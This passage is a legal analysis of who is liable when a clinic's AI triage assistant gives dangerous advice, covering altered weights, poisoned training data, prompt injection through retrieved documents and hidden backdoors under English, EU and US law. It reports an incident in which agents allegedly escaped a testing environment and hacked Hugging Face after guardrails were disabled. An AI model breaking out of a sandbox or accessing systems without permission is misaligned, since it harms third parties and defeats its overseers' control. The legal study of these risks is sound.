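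A defendant can fairly argue that Section 448 refers to the likelihood of a crime, while experiments mostly show that an attack is possible. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used their expired-website method on the two collections they searched. A real incident is better evidence of likelihood. After an attacker got malicious code into a release of Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025, it became harder for a software company to call an attack on its release process far-fetched.

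A broad view of foreseeability stops a company from arguing that it could not have anticipated the attack, but the claimant still has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have worked. The estate in *Elsroth* lost even though it could point to almost identical crimes just over three years earlier.

### When the AI acts without an attacker

A company that instead says the AI acted on its own, without interference, is in a much worse position in the taskforce's view. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An AI system is not a legal person, so the law can't treat it as an independent wrongdoer liable for the harm.

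In an English court, a company could therefore start with the knife maker's defence if an attacker caused the dangerous reply, but would probably be liable if the assistant produced the same reply unprompted. This gives companies a reason to allege tampering and claimants a reason to demand proof of it.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with part of this by adding section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant, which covers A, B and C. They may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

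Under AB 316, a company can still blame a human attacker or raise other arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The claimant also has to prove negligence or some other basis for liability. If B could not prove that anyone had tampered with the assistant, AB 316 would stop it from arguing instead that the assistant had gone wrong by itself, but B could still argue that it had tested the assistant with proper care.

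A lawsuit against OpenAI may produce the first ruling on AB 316. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model hub. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to access them. It cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, rather than the company, did the hacking.

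*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST also relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. LASST says that OpenAI disabled the agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they couldn't solve as intended, and that responding to the incident diverted LASST's work and resources. It wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI calling the suit "completely without merit". Coverage up to 3 October 2026 reported no ruling.

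The suit is a limited guide to the clinic case. The computer crime claim depends on what OpenAI knew, whereas the patient's negligence claim depends on what A, B and C should have done. LASST's account also doesn't involve an outside attacker, so the court may never have to consider a superseding cause.

The incident raises a new possibility for tampering cases, in which another company's AI agent breaks into the site that hosts A's weights and changes them without any person intending it. If B argued that this was a third party's crime, it might have to show that someone at the other company had the necessary knowledge or intent, because California's instruction requires an intentional or criminal act by a third party and the agent is not a legal person. If nobody had that knowledge or intent, the defence could be unavailable to B even though the file had undoubtedly been changed.

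### The three attacks on the clinic's assistant

The table applies these rules to the three attacks in the clinic case. The third column shows whether the attack came after the alleged carelessness, as California's instruction requires.

| Attack | Alleged carelessness | Attack came later? | Main obstacle for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | B did not compare the two hashes | No | Few, if A's published hash was reliable |
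| Altered weights | A protected its download page badly | Yes | Showing that A owed the patient a duty |
| Poisoned data | A did not screen its training text properly | Usually not | Showing that better screening would have caught the text |
| Hostile document | C imported documents without checking them | Only if C set up the import before the attacker added the instructions | Showing that a check would have found the hidden instructions |
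| Hostile document | B let retrieved text act as instructions | Yes | Showing that B had a workable safer design |

The patient's strongest claim is against B for the altered weights. B had both hashes on 20 March and did not compare them. Comparing hashes is meant to catch altered files, so under section 449 the alteration can't excuse B. An English court could reach the same result through *Stansbie* or the taskforce's exception for preventable misuse. A is in a better position because it published a hash that would have exposed the alteration. The taskforce also thinks a developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

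A may well escape liability for poisoned data by arguing that reasonable screening would have missed the text, since effective poison can look as ordinary as the documents that Hu and colleagues planted. To show that A's carelessness made a difference, the patient would have to prove that a careful developer would have removed such text. The attacker's act probably wasn't a superseding cause, because this type of attack was known and usually came before A's failure to screen.

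C's liability for the hostile document depends largely on how it got in. If C's software automatically imported pages that anyone could edit, C created the opportunity and should have realised that someone might use it. C would have a much better case if the document was a trusted supplier's guideline containing text that no human reader could see. The patient could argue that prompt injection was a well-known weakness when B sold the assistant. But no design prevents every injection, so the patient would need an expert to describe a safer design that B could have used. The estate in *Elsroth* failed to do this.

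Whichever attack took place, the patient can also claim that C should have had a clinician read each reply before the patient did. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent. Such a review protects patients from dangerous advice whatever its origin, so the harm falls within the risk that made it careless to skip the review. As in *Landeros*, the attacker's crime would be one of the dangers that medical care was supposed to detect. C could still argue that a competent clinician would have missed the error.

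In England, C might be liable even if its own staff were careful. Hospitals owe their patients a non-delegable duty, which they can't fulfil just by handing the work to someone else. In the taskforce's example, reported in Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), an NHS Trust that buys a diagnostic tool can't escape liability to a patient by arguing that a defect in the tool was the developer's fault. If C owes the same kind of duty, B's failure to compare the hashes could make C liable to the patient, leaving C to seek a contribution from B. The example doesn't cover a tool that a stranger altered even though everyone in the chain took reasonable care. C would have a good argument that it wasn't liable in that case, because liability for breach of a non-delegable duty traditionally requires that one of them was careless.

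## Product liability when a model was vulnerable or was altered after release

Without proof that A, B or C was careless, the patient may still win a product liability claim if a defect caused the injury. Much of the argument about what the company should have foreseen then becomes irrelevant. The patient faces a different problem if the maker released a sound product and an attacker made it dangerous later.

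The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, deals with this problem in detail, but only for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. In the clinic case, A released its model in March 2026 and the patient got the bad advice that September, so the older Directive of 1985 governs the claim. To see how the new rules work, suppose every event happened a year later.

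### Software as a product

The 1985 Directive covered movable goods and electricity, which left doubt about software. Article 4(1) of the new Directive removes that doubt by listing software as a product. Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text prepared for signature, includes AI systems as software. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but aren't binding. Software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so B's assistant is a product.

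The same recital excludes "information", such as the contents of an e-book or bare source code. A could argue that a file of weights is information because it is only a list of numbers, but weights determine what a program does when it runs, and one reason the recital gives for covering software is that it can cause damage "through its execution". Even if weights weren't a product on their own, they would be a component of B's assistant, because components can be intangible.

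B might argue that wrong medical advice is only information. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a reader had a painful reaction after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, which should have been minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice had nothing to do with the printed paper that carried it. B's assistant is different because the software itself produces the advice.

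### When a vulnerability is a defect

Under Article 7, the court considers all the circumstances when it decides how much safety people are entitled to expect. These include foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, the effects of other connected products and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. If a product exists to prevent damage, the court also considers its failure to do so. The patient could argue that this applies to an assistant meant to get urgent cases to a doctor in time.

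A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so B could not rely on a line telling patients that the assistant is no substitute for a doctor. According to Recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can also make a product defective. If B's assistant follows instructions in any document it retrieves, it may therefore be defective before anyone attacks it.

This doesn't mean that every successful attack proves a defect. People aren't entitled to expect software that nobody can break into, and under Article 7(3), a safer later version is not enough to show that the earlier one was defective. The patient still needs evidence of what protection people could reasonably expect. That evidence may resemble the evidence for a negligence claim, but B can't defend itself by showing how hard its engineers tried.

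Under recital 30, a court should be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If other companies had downloaded the altered file with the hash e902, a ruling that B's copy was defective could make it easier for their customers to prove a defect too.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, along with the manufacturer of a defective component that caused the product's defect. As the assistant's manufacturer, B is also liable for damage from the components it built in, including A's model. A is liable only if its model was defective. If either company is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

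Someone who changes another company's product can become a manufacturer as well. This requires a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control, after which the person puts the product on the market or into service. Product safety law may define what is substantial. If it doesn't, Article 4(18) sets two conditions:

- The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
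- It also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

Turning a general model into a triage assistant changes its purpose and creates a medical hazard. But if A had considered medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment, the first condition might not be met. B is the assistant's manufacturer either way, so the definition matters more to C. C could become liable without fault if it fine-tuned the assistant on its own patients' records to do a job B had not foreseen. Adding documents in the way B intended probably would not make C liable in this way.

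A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This defence works well for a garage that replaces a car's brakes and is then sued over the airbags. But fine-tuning often changes numbers throughout a model, so C would struggle to identify an unaffected part.

An attacker who alters a model's weights may also make a substantial modification, but becomes a manufacturer only by supplying the altered model or putting it into service in the course of a commercial activity. Most saboteurs don't do that, so the patient would have to sue them under the ordinary law on deliberate wrongs.

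### Defects that appear after release

Article 11(1)(c) contains the traditional excuse. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The excuse suits a bicycle, which its maker can't adjust after selling it. A software company can often change its product every week, so Article 11(2) withdraws the excuse for defects that are due to any of the following, if it is within the manufacturer's control:

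- a digital service that the product needs in order to work
- software, including updates
- a lack of the updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

Article 4(5) defines control to include changes that the manufacturer makes itself and changes by others that it authorises or consents to. A manufacturer also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through someone else.

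Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

Suppose B sells the assistant in March 2027, when nobody knows of any serious weakness in it. In June, researchers publish a way to make it obey hidden instructions. B could fix this with an update but does nothing, and in September an attacker uses the method against the patient. B cannot escape liability by arguing that the assistant was safe by the standards of March, because the defect is the missing security update, which B could have supplied. Article 13 also prevents B from reducing what it owes by blaming the attacker. An American court hearing a negligence claim might have to consider at length whether the attacker's crime was a superseding cause.

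B would be in a better position if it had supplied the update and C had failed to install it. Recital 51 excludes liability for a missing update when installing it is beyond the manufacturer's control. The Directive doesn't oblige B to provide updates, but B may have to pay for the harm if it doesn't.

### Whether an attacker's change is within the manufacturer's control

The Directive is less clear about an attacker who changes the weights. Suppose B sold a sound assistant, and in June 2027 someone broke into C's server and edited the weights, making the assistant dangerous. B can argue that the defect arose after the sale and that B had no control over the change.

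The patient would reply that B can still send updates. Under recital 19, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. The weights are software, and Article 11(2) removes the excuse for defects due to software, whether or not the manufacturer wrote it. B might also have been able to check the hash of C's copy remotely and restore the original.

B would point to the first part of the definition of control, which covers other people's modifications only if the manufacturer authorises or consents to them. An attacker has no such permission. Recital 50 similarly describes software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies it or agrees to its supply. If the ability to send updates were enough to bring every unauthorised change within the manufacturer's control, the words about consent would add little, and there would be less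 need for a separate rule on missing security updates. Article 13 also assumes that the product has a defect besides the third party's act.

No court has ruled on this, but B's reading seems to fit the wording better. B may still be liable, because the patient can rely on a different defect. If the assistant would load any weights file without checking a signature, that weakness existed when B sold the assistant. A court could treat the weakness as the defect and the attacker's edit as the third party's act, and B would then be liable for the whole loss. B would have a much stronger defence if the assistant did check signatures and the attacker had used an administrator's stolen password to switch the check off.

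An attack through B's own update system would be worse for B. An attacker used a similar route to get malicious code into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. B could say that nobody there meant to send the altered weights, but B's system supplied them, and C had every reason to install them. Recital 49 offers B some support, since it would exempt a company if someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the company's will. That exemption better fits a developer whose unreleased weights are stolen and published than a company that sends out a corrupted update to a product it already sells.

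A has even less control over its published weights, because it can publish a corrected version but can't install it on B's computers. The patient might argue that A's open licence authorises everyone to modify the model, which would bring their modifications within A's control. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making its integration possible or by failing to forbid it. A licence goes further because it gives express permission, but permission to fine-tune a model hardly covers breaking into a server and sabotaging the model there.

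### A backdoor that nobody could have found

Suppose that A's model contained a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described, and that it was discovered only because an input containing the trigger appeared in C's logs. The defect existed at release, so A can't claim that it arose later. A's best hope is the state-of-knowledge defence in Article 11(1)(e), also called the development risk defence. A must prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market or while it was within A's control.

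Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so what A's own staff knew is irrelevant, and a small developer can't rely on never having heard of backdoor scanners. But A could succeed by showing that the best methods of the time would have missed this backdoor, without proving mathematically that detection was impossible.

If A hosted the model and kept updating it, the recital's wording suggests that the defence applies only if the backdoor remained undiscoverable for as long as A had control. A scanner published in 2028 could then defeat the defence for an injury in 2029, even if nobody could have found the backdoor in 2027.

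There is also a dispute about what has to be undiscoverable. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to show which bags did. The English High Court, applying rules based on the 1985 Directive, rejected the defence because the risk was already known. Germany's highest civil court had taken a similar view in a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a flaw the bottler could not detect.

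On that approach, A's best scientific evidence would damage its case, because the theorem suggesting that A could not find the backdoor also shows that experts had known since 2022 that such backdoors were possible. A could answer that infected blood was a regular and measurable part of the supply, whereas nobody has shown that any released language model contains a cryptographic backdoor. If a theoretical possibility were enough to rule out the defence, few software companies could rely on it. Courts could reasonably accept either argument, and the English decision does not bind courts in the EU.

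The defence would not help B with the altered weights. It covers defects that nobody could discover, and B could have discovered this one by comparing two hashes.

### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If A were a university that published its weights for research, the patient could not use the Directive against it, but could still hold B liable for a defect in the model. A company that gives its weights away may not be exempt, since supply free of charge can still be commercial. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for personal data for most purposes. The patient might also argue that A's release was commercial because it was meant to attract customers to A's paid services. A's licence matters too, because recital 14 describes open-source software as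 software that anyone may run, copy, study, change and share.

Only people can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the attack had also destroyed C's equipment and patient records, C would need another legal basis to recover that loss. The patient's loss of 1,000,000 euros must result from an injury, because a purely financial loss is not enough. Medical costs and lost income qualify, while compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

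Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market. The limit rises to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, but this extension would not cover a backdoor that stays dormant for eleven years and then causes an immediate injury.

Claimants can also use the new rules for a product sold before the starting date if it was substantially modified after that date, because the modified product counts as new. Under recital 40, this includes modifications made by software update. If B had sold the assistant in 2026 and then changed it substantially in January 2027, the new rules would probably cover the updated version.

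### National laws before the deadline

A directive generally binds companies only through national legislation, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary had finished by 24 June 2026. Another 13 countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, were still preparing legislation, and the remaining 13, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant public progress. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but the patient can't enforce the Directive itself against a private company.

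The countries are not supposed to depart from the Directive's level of protection except where it gives them a choice, as it does with the state-of-knowledge defence. Faegre Drinker found that Finland would continue not to allow the defence. Draft laws in the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden kept it, and Germany's kept it except for genetically engineered products. Hungary limited it for medicines. A developer whose model had an undiscoverable backdoor could therefore be held liable in Finland but not in Germany.

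### American law

In the United States, the patient might first have to show that an AI model is a product. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, in an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), describes how one online gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another. The Restatement (Third) volume on product liability, published in 1998, covers tangible goods and other items that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida allowed product claims over defects in a chatbot app to proceed, but not claims over the ideas or expression in it. B would probably describe the reply to the patient as expression, while the patient would call it a malfunction.

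Duffourc also argues that the usual tests for a defect fit AI badly. They were designed for products with a fixed condition, but AI products have something closer to behaviour, and the law has standards of behaviour only for people and organisations.

But those tests work fairly well for altered weights. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. B meant to build on the file with hash 7c1e but built on the one with hash e902. If the attacker's changes caused the bad advice, B sold an assistant that differed from the one it had designed. The patient would not need to prove that B should have compared the hashes.

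Vulnerability to hostile documents would be a design defect, since every copy of the assistant has it. Many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, so the patient would again need an expert to describe one. Poisoned training data is harder to classify. Every copy matches the model that A released, but A never intended to include the poison. The patient could compare the poisoned data to a contaminated ingredient, which courts treat as a manufacturing defect.

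American law protects makers more than the Directive does when someone alters a product after sale. Under section 402A of the Restatement (Second), strict liability applies only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change". In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for the alteration, however foreseeable it was. Courts in some other states hold makers liable for alterations they could have foreseen.

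If an attacker edited the weights on C's server after the sale, B could rely on *Robinson* in New York. The patient would have to argue that the assistant was defective when sold because it accepted altered weights. That is also the patient's best argument under the Directive, but in New York B could answer that it sold a safe product and someone else disabled its protection.

### The United Kingdom's 1987 Act and its review

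In Great Britain, the patient would probably have no product liability claim. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods" and electricity. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, from the Society for Computers and Law, reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the Act typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product. If B had sold its assistant in a bedside device, the patient could sue B without proving negligence. Because C downloaded the assistant, the patient would have to prove negligence, even if both versions had identical weights. Freshfields quotes the taskforce as saying that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means the patient would bear the loss.

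The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. Freshfields notes that the terms mention AI's opacity, even to its developers, and possible latent defects in new technologies.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* summarises the provisional proposals the Commission published in October 2026. The proposals would include software and AI systems in the definition of a product and treat a download as a form of supply. They would also clarify who is liable after a substantial modification, and would keep the existing defences but adapt them for digital products.

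The 1987 Act excuses a producer if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, and it has no equivalent of the Directive's exception for software that the producer still controls. If Parliament extended the Act to software without changing this defence, a company could escape liability for a security weakness that it had created with a later update, even if someone used that weakness to tamper with a model. The Act's state-of-knowledge defence is also worded more generously to producers than the EU's, because it depends on whether producers of similar products might have been expected to discover the defect. In 1997, however, the EU's Court of Justice refused to find that this wording broke EU law.

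The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government has also promised a 2027 consultation on who should be liable for such breaches. It has not yet decided whether that could lead to civil claims or only to duties on software vendors. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU Directive but had made no significant progress by June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker. The patient's rights could therefore eventually depend on whether the clinic is in Northern Ireland or Great Britain.

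### The altered weights under each system

The table gives B's likely position if the patient proves that altered weights caused the injury. The first row is the clinic case, moved to 2027, and the other rows vary the date of the attack. The American column assumes the court treats software as a product.

| Where the alteration happened | New EU Directive | American product liability | UK Act of 1987 |
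|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B, before B sold the assistant | Liable for a defective component | Probably liable for a manufacturing defect | No claim, because C downloaded the assistant |
| On C's server, after the sale | Liable if weak protection made the assistant defective | Often not liable, unless the assistant's design was already defective | No claim |
| In an update sent through B's hijacked system | Probably liable | Uncertain, but B itself supplied the altered version | No claim |

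In the clinic case, B can't use the Directive's excuse for later defects, and A's or an attacker's responsibility for the bad file doesn't help B. Even if B had compared the hashes and the attacker had defeated the check, B could still be liable, since taking care is not a defence.

A's liability depends on where the attacker made the change. If someone intercepted the file on its way to B, A supplied a sound model and should not be liable. If someone replaced the file on A's download page, A could argue that its model was sound when it reached the market on 3 March and was altered later. The patient would answer that each download is a separate product. In its guidance on product safety rules, the European Commission treats each individual item, rather than a whole product line, as being placed on the market. If a court did the same with downloads, the copy B received would have been defective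 from the moment A's page supplied it. A would then be liable along with B, even though A had published a hash that would have revealed the change.

Unlike A and B, C only used the assistant to provide a service, and the Directive does not cover services as such. Unless C had substantially modified the assistant, the patient would have to sue C in negligence or under the law governing medical care. The patient would have to sue all three companies on those grounds if the case keeps its original dates and the national court decides that the 1985 rules don't cover software.

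## Who loses when tampering can be neither proved nor ruled out

A court has to decide the patient's claim even if the experts never establish what went wrong with the assistant. Each side has certain points to prove, and if the evidence leaves one of them open, the side that had to prove it loses on that point.

The patient has to prove fault or a defect, and that it caused the loss. A judge need not choose the most likely explanation. When the ship *Popi M* sank in calm weather, its owners claimed on their insurance and blamed a collision with a submerged submarine, while the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine very improbable but accepted it because he found the insurers' explanation even less convincing. In 1985, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the decision because the judge could have found that the owners had not proved their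 case. Ordinary error has a probability of 40 per cent in the first section's invented figures, so it would also remain unproved.

A defendant who blames a possible attacker does not always have to prove there was one. If B suggests that someone may have broken into C's server, B is denying that its own product caused the loss, so it only has to raise enough doubt to bring the probability of the patient's case down to 50 per cent. But if B's carelessness contributed to the loss and B argues that an attacker's crime excuses B, California's jury instruction requires B to prove the crime.

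The patient can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing a claim that succeeds under several explanations, such as that C should have had a clinician read each reply. Another is a product liability claim against B, because altered weights and poisoned data would both make the assistant defective when B sold it, as would ordinary error if it was serious enough. Together, these explanations have a probability of 75 per cent, so a court willing to add them up could hold B liable without deciding which was correct.

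### What a positive scan proves

A test for tampering means little without some idea of how common tampering is. Take a new set of invented figures, in which 2 per cent of the models that give a harmful reply have altered weights. A scanner flags 80 per cent of altered models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Of 10,000 such models, 200 are altered, and the scanner flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 clean models. The chance that a flagged model is altered is therefore:

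160 / (160 + 490) ≈ 25 per cent

An expert could truthfully tell a jury that the scanner clears 95 per cent of clean models. The jury might wrongly conclude that a model the scanner flagged has a 95 per cent chance of having been tampered with.

Suppose investigators also find an unexplained login to the server that held the weights, and that such a login is 20 times more likely if someone altered the model than if no one did. If this finding is independent of the scan, it multiplies the odds of tampering by 20, from 160:490 to 3,200:490. The probability rises to about 87 per cent.

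With only the scan, the patient would win on the issue of tampering, whether the defendant had to prove it or the patient had to disprove it. With both findings, the defendant would win on that issue either way.

The starting figure, called the prior, makes a large difference:

| Prior chance of tampering | After a positive scan | After the scan and the login |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 39% |
| 2% | 25% | 87% |
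| 10% | 64% | 97% |

Nobody knows the right prior for a real case. Victims may not notice or disclose an attack, so a count of known attacks is too low by an unknown amount. Experts can also disagree about which models to count. The rate for all medical assistants might be much lower than the rate for those whose makers never checked the files they downloaded.

The findings also may not be independent. If an engineer logged in to install a legitimate update, that update could explain both the login and the unusual weights that set off the scanner. Among flagged models, the login might then be only twice as likely with tampering as without it, and the final probability of tampering would be about 40 per cent. The scanner's error rates are uncertain too, since researchers have measured real scanners mostly on backdoors they planted themselves. The 87 per cent is also only the probability that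 someone altered the weights, and the alteration may have been unrelated to the patient's symptoms.

English judges are wary of this kind of calculation. In *Nulty v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), a case about a fire with several possible causes, the Court of Appeal objected to giving a past event a percentage chance, because the event either happened or did not. The calculation can still show that an expert has ignored how rare tampering may be.

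### The American malfunction doctrine

American product liability law sometimes lets a claimant prove that a product was defective without identifying the defect. Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) volume on product liability, which the commentary *Restatement Third, Torts* quotes in full, sets two conditions. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and a defect that existed at the time of sale must have at least contributed to it in the particular case.

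A patient who received one wrong answer would have trouble meeting the first condition. JD Supra's *A Bridge Too Far* describes *Black v. DJO Global* (2021), in which Idaho's highest court rejected the doctrine because the alleged failure was a known risk that could occur even when the product worked as intended. B could make the same argument about language models, since in tests by Cai and colleagues they gave some dangerous answers even when no one was attacking them. The doctrine would fit better if the assistant gave the same absurd advice to every patient who used a certain phrase.

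To meet the second condition, the patient would need evidence against a break-in at C after the sale, such as a matching hash for C's copy of the assistant. Courts generally don't expect a claimant to rule out every possible cause, so B should have to point to some sign of an attack before the patient has to answer it. The patient does not have to rule out tampering before the sale, because the assistant would then have been defective when B sold it.

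This condition also makes it awkward to sue B and C together. Evidence that C carelessly let in a hostile document supports the negligence claim against C, but it also adds a possible cause that the patient has to rule out in the claim against B.

*A Broken Theory* (Beglinger, 2019) argues that surgical robots need a different doctrine. It begins with Roland Mracek, a prostate cancer patient whose surgical robot displayed error messages during his operation. Mracek sued the maker for his injuries and lost, partly because he had no expert evidence that ruled out other causes. The clinic's patient would face a similar difficulty, since few people can investigate a surgical robot or an AI model without its maker's help.

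A recent federal appeal narrowed the doctrine further. Millentine Coates crashed her 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands and said its airbags had gone off by themselves. The car's control module should have recorded whether they deployed before or after the impact. The trial judge in *Coates v. Ford Motor Co* (District Court of the Virgin Islands, 2025) explained that this data would normally resolve the dispute, but the module had recorded nothing. Porter (2026), writing for the appeals court in August, noted that courts typically infer an unspecified defect when the product is lost or destroyed. According to Law.co, the court held that the doctrine does not apply if the product is still available for inspection, and Coates lost.

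B could use this ruling against the patient because the weights file survives intact. The patient could reply that the weights don't show what the assistant had read before it answered, so the system as it existed that day is gone. This reply may fail, because missing crash data did not help the plaintiff in *Coates*. State courts can interpret their own law more generously.

*In re Toyota Motor Corp* (Selna, 2013), a federal trial court ruling, was more favourable to claimants. A driver had blamed a crash on her car's software. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the judge held that Georgia law did not require her to identify one precise defect when there was evidence of a malfunction and the product could not record its failures. Her experts had criticised the software's design, identified possible single points of failure and described safer alternatives. The clinic's patient could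 take the same approach by having an expert show that the assistant accepted unsigned weights and followed instructions in documents, even if the expert couldn't say which weakness had caused the reply.

### Res ipsa loquitur

The malfunction doctrine grew out of an older rule in negligence, *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The rule lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone is careless, usually when the defendant controlled whatever caused it. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to prove what the warehouse staff had done wrong. According to JD Supra, most American courts do not apply the rule to strict product liability, because it establishes negligence and not a defect.

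The clinic's patient would struggle to satisfy either part of the rule, because a careful company's language model can still give a wrong answer, and A, B and C each controlled different parts of the system.

California's highest court relaxed the requirement of control in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses was responsible. The court let him rely on the rule against all of them, which meant they had to explain what had happened. The clinic's patient could argue that A, B and C likewise hold all the evidence. But the people in *Ybarra* had all treated the same unconscious patient, whereas A may never have heard of the clinic. Courts have usually applied *Ybarra* narrowly, so it is more likely to help the patient against C and its staff than against the whole supply chain.

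### Lost logs under Rule 37(e)

If C has lost its log, an American federal court can penalise it under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule applies to electronic information that a party should have preserved because it was involved in a lawsuit or should have expected one. The party must have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, and it must be impossible to restore or replace. The penalty depends on the party's intent:

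- If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear how the log was lost.
- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against that party.

Suppose C's software deletes logs after 30 days. The patient received the advice on 9 September, and their lawyer wrote to C on 1 October. C forgot to switch off the deletion, and the software deleted the log on 9 October. C probably failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the log, but carelessness, even gross carelessness, does not justify presuming that the log was unfavourable to C. If a manager had deleted the log to hide evidence against C, the court could apply that presumption.

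If the lawyer had first written in November, C might have had no reason to expect a claim when the log disappeared, in which case Rule 37(e) would not apply. The rule also would not apply if C had never switched logging on, because there would have been no log to lose. A company that records very little can therefore be safer under this rule than one that keeps detailed logs and loses them. The patient could still argue that running a medical assistant without a log was careless, but would have to show how that carelessness contributed to the injury.

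A penalty against C may also do little to help B. If the lost log would have shown a hostile document, B has lost evidence that the weights did not cause the harm. A court can presume the worst about C, but that presumption does not establish what happened inside B's assistant.

### Missing evidence and unknowable causes in English law

English law can help a claimant even when the defendant never made a record. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a ship's worker said that noise on board had damaged his hearing, but his employer had breached its duty to measure the noise. The Court of Appeal said that if a defendant's breach of duty makes a claim hard to prove, judges should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

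Deka Chambers reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would consider this approach for AI, for instance when an application developer should have made sure the system recorded certain inputs. It could also apply to a professional who should have written down why they relied on an AI system's output. The patient would still need some evidence for the court to view benevolently. The approach is fair only against the party that caused the gap, so C's failure to keep a log should not count against A.

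The taskforce also expects experts to fill some gaps through experiments. A&O Shearman gives the example of simulations that compare the system's behaviour with different inputs or guardrails. If adding a guardrail that B had carelessly left out made the assistant give the dangerous reply far less often, the court could infer that the omission caused the patient's loss.

These methods won't help if science can't establish the cause. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that each employer was liable because its breach had materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks courts might take a similar approach to AI because it is a "black box". According to A&O Shearman,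 courts have so far applied *Fairchild* only to personal injury, which is what the clinic's patient suffered.

The patient's case looks more like *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), which *Fairchild* did not overrule. A hospital carelessly gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby became nearly blind. The oxygen could have caused this, but so could several conditions common in premature babies. The House of Lords refused to infer causation just because the hospital had added another possible cause. Altered weights, poisoned data, a hostile document and ordinary error are also different kinds of cause, and some may involve no carelessness. *Fairchild* would fit better if two suppliers had carelessly sold B the same false medical text and nobody could tell whose copies had affected the model.

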